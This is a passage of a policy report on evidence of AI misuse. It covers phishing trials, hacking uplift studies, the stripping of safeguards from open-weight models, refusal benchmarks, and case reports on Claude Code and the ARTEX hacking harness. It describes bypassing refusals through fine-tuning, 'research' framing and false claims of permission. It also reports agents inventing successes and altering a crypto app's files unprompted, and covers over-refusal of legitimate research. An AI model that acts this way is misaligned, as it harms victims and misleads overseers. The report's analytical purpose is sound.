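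In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44% of people, and emails designed by humans drew clicks from 69–79%. Heiding and colleagues take the tie in the later trial as a sign that models have improved. The models probably have improved, but the human-designed emails also did much worse in the later trial, so the two trials are not directly comparable.

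Industry publications have since repeated the 54% figure. Microsoft gives it as the click rate for automated phishing and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also quotes Microsoft's 2025 report on the 12% rate for standard attempts and a possible 50-fold rise in profit. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats all three numbers. They match Heiding and colleagues' numbers, so Microsoft was almost certainly citing that trial rather than counting clicks by its own customers. PC Gamer's headline also contrasts AI phishing with "human ones", although the human experts in the trial did just as well as the model. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), covers the same 101 people, so it and the industry publications all rely on the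 same 14 clicks.

### A field trial with 7,741 employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial at a German university, as part of its regular security training. Their software started with only an email address, looked up public information about its owner and wrote a personal message. It used small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with five minutes to research each one and two to write it.

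| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by a human | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, because it divides by emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalized messages written by a model almost triple the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect of personalization. The software could personalize emails only for people with some online presence, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. Among people with an online presence, about 7% clicked on the generic email written by the model and about 5% on the one written by a human. The click rate for personalized emails was roughly 1.5 to 2 times those rates.

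The human writer did more than twice as well as the models. This result may differ from the earlier tie because the writer tailored every message and the models were far smaller than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Heiding and colleagues used. When messages are not personalized, models and people seem to be about equal. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes an 11-month study in which roughly 9,000 university employees were sent emails that appeared to come from inside the organization. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), the model's emails in that study worked as well as those by communications professionals.

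More information about a target does not always help an attacker. In the German trial, the people with the most material online clicked least, at about 6%, partly because the models wrote vaguer emails when they had more to summarize. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 working adults to judge simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that people said they would click rose 28% with each extra level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest, but wrong or out-of-place details made people suspicious.

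### Older volunteers and longer conversations

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send 268 emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. Most volunteers received more than one email, so only 4.5% of the emails were clicked. Eight of the clicks were on emails written by Meta's chatbot, three on Grok's and one on Claude's. Nobody clicked on the emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

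Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report, notes that the trial used only nine different emails and was not designed to compare the chatbots, so these counts cannot be used to rank them. The trial also included no human-written emails, so it cannot show uplift. It does show that publicly available chatbots, with their safeguards in place, wrote messages that fooled some older people.

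A model has more opportunity to influence someone in a conversation than in a single email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied the trust-building stage of romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone for weeks before mentioning an investment. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both to be human. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. Those percentages represent about ten people and four people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Still, this is the only one of these trials in which a model clearly did better than a person, and trust-building takes up most of the labour in real scams.

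The evidence on voice phishing is weaker. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played company employees and took phone calls from an AI system that tried to extract made-up secrets from them. People may give away an invented secret more readily than their own bank details. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) is about whether people recognize a synthetic voice in a scam call, which is different from whether they do what the caller asks.

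### Profit per thousand messages

If a model only matches a skilled human, its main effect is on cost. The example below compares a thousand personal emails at two costs, using the assumptions in Heiding and colleagues' economic analysis:

- 54% of recipients click, whoever wrote the email.
- 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, averaging $136.
- The fraudster's time is worth $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage.
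- A human-written email takes 30 minutes. An automated one takes one minute of human time and four cents of computing.
- Each email also costs one cent for web addresses to send from.

| Per 1,000 emails | Human-written | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Revenue | $1,726 | $1,726 |
| Cost | $2,745 | $141 |
| **Profit** | **−$1,019** | **$1,585** |

On these assumptions, automation turns a losing business into a profitable one even if it fools no more people. A fraudster could also profitably target people who were not previously worth half an hour's work.

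The result depends heavily on the inputs, however. With the German trial's figures, a human needs only seven minutes per email and gets clicks from 24% of recipients, earning a profit of about $125 per thousand emails. The automated emails, with a click rate of 10%, would earn about $180. Automation then mostly saves the fraudster time, since a thousand emails take 17 hours instead of 117.

The weakest number in Heiding and colleagues' profit estimate is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They took it from ordinary online marketing because they had no credible figure for fraud. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money. They estimate that building the software would cost about $16,000, so a fraudster would need to reach about 10,000 people to recover that. The 50-fold increase in profit they report applies only to large audiences.

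### What a click leaves out

A click is only the first step in a fraud. The victim must usually then enter a password or send money, and the fraudster must get past any login or payment checks. The 11-month university study recorded whether people entered their login details, but most trials recorded only clicks, and none measured money lost.

Phishing emails also have to get past spam filters. Heiding and colleagues rewrote their spam email until ordinary mail programs accepted it, and the German university set its filter to let the researchers' emails through. Based on the table above, a filter would have to stop about 92% of the automated emails before the campaign lost money. Czybik and colleagues report that when they tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 in 3,949. They add that defenders could have blocked the campaign after noticing that it reused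 the same sender names.

AI models may improve phishing filters. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in an ordinary inbox.

Ethics limits how realistic these trials can be. Researchers can't defraud people to test a scam, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) says that even sending tailored phishing emails to real targets raises "substantial ethical concerns". Its researchers asked people to rate emails instead. Francia and colleagues told their participants that every message was simulated phishing, to avoid deceiving people at work with their own colleagues' names.

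Trials in real inboxes involve compromises too. The German employees could not opt out, but the university insisted on warning them beforehand, which probably lowered the click rate. Heiding and colleagues hid the purpose of their emails and explained it afterwards. Their volunteers had given their field of study and expected targeted messages, which probably raised the click rate. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often strangers would click on a criminal's emails, so the comparisons between groups within each trial are more useful.

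### Whether restriction could prevent phishing

The models in the German trial had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the largest would take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming computer. The whole process cost less than three cents per email. Nobody has established how small a model could be and still work, but 14 billion parameters was enough to beat generic phishing. Anyone can already download models of that size.

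The small models struggled to write well-structured emails until the researchers fine-tuned them on examples from GPT-4o, a hosted model. Restricting hosted models might have made that step harder in 2023, but it would hardly matter now, because much larger open-weight models are available and a person could also write the examples.

A better model might still be more dangerous. Czybik and colleagues found in a small side test that ChatGPT compiled better profiles of people than their local models did, and the human writer's 24% suggests room for improvement. But withholding a new model would deny attackers only its advantage over the best downloadable models, which no trial has measured. For ordinary phishing emails, restriction would probably stop almost no attackers. Its effect is less certain for long conversations, where the quality of the model may matter more.

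Refusals are not much more promising, because harmful requests look like harmless ones. Heiding and colleagues found that models often refused to write a "phishing email", but the refusals were easy to avoid. They warned that stricter refusals would block legitimate work. Romance scams are even harder to recognize. Gressel and colleagues ran romance scam conversations through three popular safety filters. The filters flagged none of them, because each message is simply friendly when read on its own.

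A company that hosts an AI model and monitors its use could catch an account that researches thousands of strangers and writes to each under a false name, but it could not catch a fraudster who runs a small model at home.

### People attempting intrusions

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the only sizeable controlled trial of hacking, carried out at RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of several steps. Half had leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

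Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. The trial was too small to show whether these gains were real. With about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more if roughly half the participants succeeded, and dividing people by skill made the groups being compared even smaller.

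AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, much as it helped beginners get started in the laboratory trial. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either, and it leaves out everyone who failed. Unlike the laboratory trial, this one used models with working safeguards. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times, so models without safeguards might have helped more.

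A hacking contest produced a larger but less reliable comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled or committed.

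The RAND trial's main weakness is its age. Its participants used chatbots and had up to eight hours. In a follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using two models from early 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when it got stuck.

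Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with novices using such agents, so there is no measurement of the uplift for 2026. The uplift is probably much larger than in 2025, at least against undefended targets like these, because a beginner no longer has to understand the steps or carry them out. But restriction would come too late for this level of ability, because the stronger of the two models, Opus 4.6, was already on general sale, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has since slightly outperformed it on AISI's 32-step attack.

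## Experiments on safeguards: hosted models and downloadable ones

The case for keeping weights private depends on safeguards holding better on a hosted model than on a downloadable one. Experiments mostly support this, but they also suggest that many hosts make little use of this advantage.

### Removing safeguards from downloaded models

In 2026 researchers at RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads the work, said in a RAND interview that the models were about as capable as the leading ones and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards.

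Guerra gave no prices, but in earlier experiments researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for under $200. Most attackers would not need to spend that, because Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, ran a pilot test of 27 models, including two whose safeguards had been removed. One of the two complied with 89% of harmful requests and the other with all of them. These rates don't measure whether the answers were correct.

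Stripping the refusals from a model sometimes makes it perform measurably worse. The outcome is less predictable for very large models, although people have stripped Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. A skilled team can avoid most of the damage. When OpenAI removed the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, the refusal rate fell to almost zero and the model did as well as before on a test of graduate-level science. An amateur who downloads a model that someone else has stripped may get a less capable one.

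Few people own the hardware to run the largest downloadable models, but someone could remove the safeguards from one and sell access to it from a country that doesn't object. This host would be able to monitor users and refuse requests, but wouldn't want to.

Some companies now offer separate filters for open-weight models, to replace the ones a host would run. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, screens text and images against written rules. These filters can help a business that wants to control what its customers do, but an attacker can run the model without them.

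### How often models refuse when nobody has tampered with them

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot covered 23 open-weight and four closed models. The testers asked each question once, without trying to get around a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

The testers also checked whether the answers added anything to a web search. They had software run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much more the answers provided. Almost a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate operational detail.

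This comparison is better evidence of uplift than a refusal rate, but a single bad answer is a low threshold when each model answered about 90 questions on average. The baseline was web search alone, so the pilot doesn't measure marginal risk. Many of the questions were about explosives or evading the police, which are outside the five threats considered here.

Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Safety did not depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed. Four closed models are too few to support a general comparison, but the result counts against the idea that hosting a model makes it safe, because developers still have to build the safeguards and some hosts have built weak ones.

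Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, although the technical content was the same. A host that vets its users can check such claims, and it can also notice when one account keeps rephrasing a question. At a refusal rate of 57%, five independent attempts would all fail only about 6% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a host needs to monitor accounts as well as train its model to refuse.

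### Larger gaps in biology

Tests devoted to biology find a wider gap between open and closed models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a set of 542 questions, all written by hand by 15 specialists. They divide the questions by who should get an answer:

| Questions | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | 249 | Nobody among general users |
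| Research that could be misused | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. On the first two groups of questions, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Every open-weight model refused less than half of these questions, and a few very capable closed models had the highest refusal rates. Many of the models that rarely refused were old or small, so the full range exaggerates the differences between current models.

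Nearly every model in this test answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to the boundary. The test did not include attempts to get around refusals, so it measures how models respond to a person who asks plainly.

Hosts can also change their safeguards without releasing a new model. Over three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous questions rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter to its service. The model still answered as many harmless questions as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. These changes can therefore also make a model less safe, and a test result may be out of date within weeks.

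Some of the best protection is outside a model's weights. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company providing access predicted the refusal rate, but the developer's country did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, though this estimate is very uncertain (6 to 78 times, allowing for the small number of models). Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, so *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the service rather than the models' weights. If so, downloadable versions of those models would lack most of the protection.

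Many of those prompts described legitimate research, so a high refusal rate is partly a drawback, and it may be a greater one when agents do longer jobs. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) compared 61 routine research tasks with 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. The models refused the routine tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often. Most refusals came from the hosts' filters, which acted before the model began to reason. Models that had room to reason showed some ability to detect more of the real threats. These results are less favourable than BioTIER's, probably because a filter can detect a dangerous question more easily than a dangerous purpose hidden in an ordinary-looking task.

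### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

An open-weight model and a closed one drew attention in the summer of 2026 for responding differently to safety tests. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested the open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

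*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's CAISI, reports a more mixed result. The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past refusals), and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when the testers asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits for known flaws, without mentioning a malicious purpose, it refused none of ten tasks.

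Both results can be right because they depend on how the request was worded. GLM-5.2 would help an attacker with important parts of an intrusion if he left out his motive. On sensitive biology questions, the model complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not test a version with the safeguards removed, so its results are a lower limit on how much help someone could get from the downloaded model.

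Hosted safeguards also fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many topics in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The host can fix such flaws, but an attacker may already have what they wanted by then. SecureBio says even the strictest hosted safeguards offer little security while a permissive open-weight model of nearly equal ability is free to download.

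### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish a model's weights can test what the model could do without its safeguards, on the assumption that somebody will remove them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could.

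OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. This is close to the group that Shevlane and Dafoe thought would gain most from publication. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version to answer biology questions and use a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

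The table compares the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, and of the competing open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
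| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

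The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. On the written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version beat the experts, who scored about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals changed nothing, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as poor use of tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a copy of some software, but would risk discovery by doing so on a live network.

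OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI says this finding contributed to its decision to release the weights. It relied on the model's limited abilities and the availability of similar downloadable models, rather than on gpt-oss's safeguards, which the assumed attacker could remove.

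The comparison with rivals probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same training. The comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker using o3 would still have had to get past OpenAI's filters and monitoring. An open-weight model with equal ability therefore carries more risk. Wallace and colleagues also used simple harnesses and fairly small training datasets, and attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as the weights exist.

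Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that comparing a release only with existing models lets small increases in risk add up. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued.

Few developers test their open-weight models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one had been evaluated with all four approaches, and most had been evaluated with none.

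### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, but further training can undo it. Developers can also filter that information out of the training data, so that an attacker has to train the model on it first.

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either ordinary or filtered text. The filter looked for terms associated with biological threats. One version removed every document with enough of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

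The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology relevant to weapons but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, in 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

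By the usual rule of thumb, training a model this small for ten thousand steps would take one modern GPU about nine hours and cost perhaps $30, not counting the work of collecting the text. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. The experiment shows that filtering is much harder to undo than refusal training, but it provides little evidence about whether filtering would stop a well-funded attacker.

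Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, because the filtered models could use it. A model with a web browser might find that information itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of harmful material, helped in some cases. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

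A filtered model could still be less useful to a novice, who may not know which document to look for or whether to trust it. The trials with people suggest that these judgments are a large part of what novices lack. Nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial with filtered models, so this remains a guess.

Larger models may be harder to filter. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Even the unfiltered model in the experiment got only about half of the four-option questions right, so it had little knowledge to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

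OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several sets of biological data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that halving. This is consistent with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all of a subject, whereas halving it leaves plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on how a developer does the filtering, and they complain that developers seldom publish enough detail to compare methods. Filtering has also disappointed in specialised models trained on DNA and protein sequences, where Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist and be recoverable.

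### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Knowledge specific to biological weapons is a tiny part of biology. A developer can remove much of it and still have a model that explains genetics or helps a doctor read a paper. Removing it mainly affects scientists who study dangerous pathogens, and they could use a hosted model after an identity check. Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers exclude the most dangerous material from training and offer material of intermediate risk only through access-controlled models.

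Hacking has no such separate body of knowledge. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, whether to use them or to fix them, and both need a model that understands ordinary programs. Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely entangled skills as an open problem. A developer could leave texts about attacks out of the training data, but a good programming model might work out much of their content or read it online. Guan and colleagues built an adaptive worm that used published instructions for flaws its model had never seen in training.

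OpenAI's test also suggests that hacking depends on general skills. Special training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking, because the model mostly failed at managing time and using tools. Keeping it bad at hacking would have meant keeping it bad at those skills too, and few people would then want to use it for programming.

Even in biology, filtering the training data of the next open-weight model will not remove hazardous information from the models that people can already download. It could still keep new models from adding to what those models provide, if most leading developers do it.

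### Tamper resistance in 2026

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile training a safeguard survives, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay finds that safeguards are improving but remain far too easy to defeat. It adds that altering a model used to require engineering skill, but AI agents can increasingly do that work, leaving cost as the main obstacle for an attacker.

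Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo the safeguards on any model. They think the most developers can realistically do is make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome. That would still help against an attacker with little money or patience. Guerra is unsure whether researchers will ever achieve tamper-resistant safeguards. He says safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme.

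A developer can measure how hard a model's safeguards are to remove before publishing the model for download. It can host the model first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and have testers try to remove the safeguards in the meantime. For biology, the useful measure would be the cost of making the new model more dangerous than the models people can already download. If that costs a few hundred dollars, the developer should judge the release as though the model had no safeguards.

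## Case reports: misuse that has been observed

Nobody sees all the misuse of AI models. The operator of a hosted model sees what its users request, but rarely what happens to their victims. Security companies see the victims' computers and sometimes the attackers' servers, but they often can't tell which model the attackers used. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody else sees their requests.

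### How cases come to light

Much of the best evidence exists because attackers or their software made mistakes. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study one hacking campaign in detail because the hacker's AI agent accidentally put his working files on the open internet. Check Point, another security company, read the databases of ten badly configured servers running ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. Amazon found more ARTEX users when their agents contacted Amazon's decoy servers and sent records of their work, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

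These methods mostly catch careless attackers, and they catch more users of hosted models than of private ones. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, for example, draws on logs left on a user's computer by programs connected to hosted models. Hosts can also search accounts on their own services for abuse.

When hosts look for abuse and nobody can do the same for private models, the known cases will overrepresent hosted models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 attackers use hosted models and another 100 run models privately. Security companies discover 5% of each group, and hosts independently discover 30% of their own abusers. The public would then hear of about 34 attackers with hosted models and five with private ones. Hosted models would account for 87% of the known cases, although only half of the attackers used them.

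Some hosts also look harder for misuse than others. Anthropic publishes what it finds, so Claude may well be overrepresented in the reports. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models appear in many of the cases below, did not respond to a request for comment on hackers' use of them, according to a syndicated story that NDTV republished. The security companies have a commercial interest, since they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

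Counting every mention of Claude Code as misuse of the Claude model would overstate the model's role, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also works with other companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that an attacker who stole data from the banks ran some of his Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state campaign in which DeepSeek did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands.

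### Intrusions with American models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The hackers had tricked the model into taking part. Anthropic said only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

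Claude mainly added labour by letting a small team pursue many targets at once. Its weights were already private, so withholding them could not have prevented the campaign, but Anthropic was able to notice it and close the accounts because it hosted the model. Checking who was using the agent and whether they had permission to test those targets might have stopped the campaign earlier, though a state-backed group might still have got past the check with a false identity or a stolen account.

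Other attackers have since used the same approach. In a story republished by NDTV, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company's network, then posed as an engineer doing security work in order to use Claude Code to move through it. A partner of The Gentlemen, a ransomware business, used it against at least six organisations, according to ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*. IT Voice (2026) reports that one operator had an AI system carry out more than 5,000 commands in attacks on nine Mexican government agencies.

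Cisco Talos found that most of the attackers in its logs got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. Claiming to have permission was often enough. A security tester with real permission would make the same claim, so a model can't tell the two apart from the wording alone, but a host can if it asks for proof of identity and of who owns the target. These cases therefore support trusted access more than they support withholding a model from everyone.

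Refusals can also come too late. One man in the Talos logs, who seemed to know little about programming, had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object once it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but it had already given him a basic version.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that attackers had probably developed with AI. Google sees more evidence of misuse than most companies because it hosts the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. But finished code carries no reliable record of who or what wrote it, so even Google could only call AI's role probable.

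Withholding the best models might hinder attacks of this kind the most. In the July tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, the strongest closed models produced complete exploits and the open-weight Kimi K3 did not. That difference would matter to an attacker who needs a new exploit, but most of the attackers in the next group of cases did not need one.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. It contains no model, so the user connects one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and sets a goal. Several agents then divide the work and run ordinary hacking tools. Shivam (2026) notes in *ARTEX explained* that users can set rules to keep the agents within an authorised target, but that ARTEX does not technically enforce them.

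Criminals and spies were using it within weeks. The table shows what several of them attempted and the known results. The first four rows are based on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), with one figure from The Vanguard USA (2026). The last three give Check Point's findings, as reported by IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

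| Campaign | Aimed at | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | Several financial firms | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
| Storm-0940, through the software company ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | About 140 reported compromised, nine confirmed with later activity |
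| iPhone signing certificates | 10 services | More than 300 certificates stolen, three of them usable |
| Game accounts | 13 trading sites | More than 190,000 logins stolen, about 6,000 probably working |
| Cryptocurrency theft | 292 targets | No money stolen |

Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days from 17 October, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike, the security company that found the campaign, told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of them, or roughly 140, had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence about some of these. It confirmed that in nine of them the attackers had taken further action once inside, such as installing a backdoor (a hidden way back in).

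The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. The nine confirmed intrusions are a minimum, because CrowdStrike can confirm an intrusion only where it has enough evidence from the victim. The operator also told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software, where the company would see the least activity.

News reports are similarly unclear about whether the ConnectWise figures count attempted or successful access. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins. On the lower figure, about 7% of the attempts led to a known compromise. The FBI's alert of 13 November does not independently confirm any of this. Cybernews notes that the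 alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

People were still directing some of these attacks closely. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points and that, in the attack on a Greek government body, he gave the agents a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory containing authentication keys that still worked. The agents used the keys well, but the keys' owner could have shut the attackers out by changing them, whatever model the attackers had.

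The man who stole iPhone certificates did much less. These certificates let someone sign apps so that iPhones will install them from outside Apple's store. For about two weeks he mostly asked the agents for progress updates. Check Point estimated that the models cost him between $700 and $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each of the three certificates that passed every check. He might have made a profit, depending on what he could sell them for.

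In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents exchanged more than 400,000 messages and found 230 weaknesses, but the attacker's wallet stayed empty. Some agents wrongly reported a theft because a payment service had returned the word "success". The agents could still do damage. One used credentials it had found to alter files that a cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone app, although it had not been instructed to attack that way. Someone later restored the original file.

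### Withdrawing ARTEX

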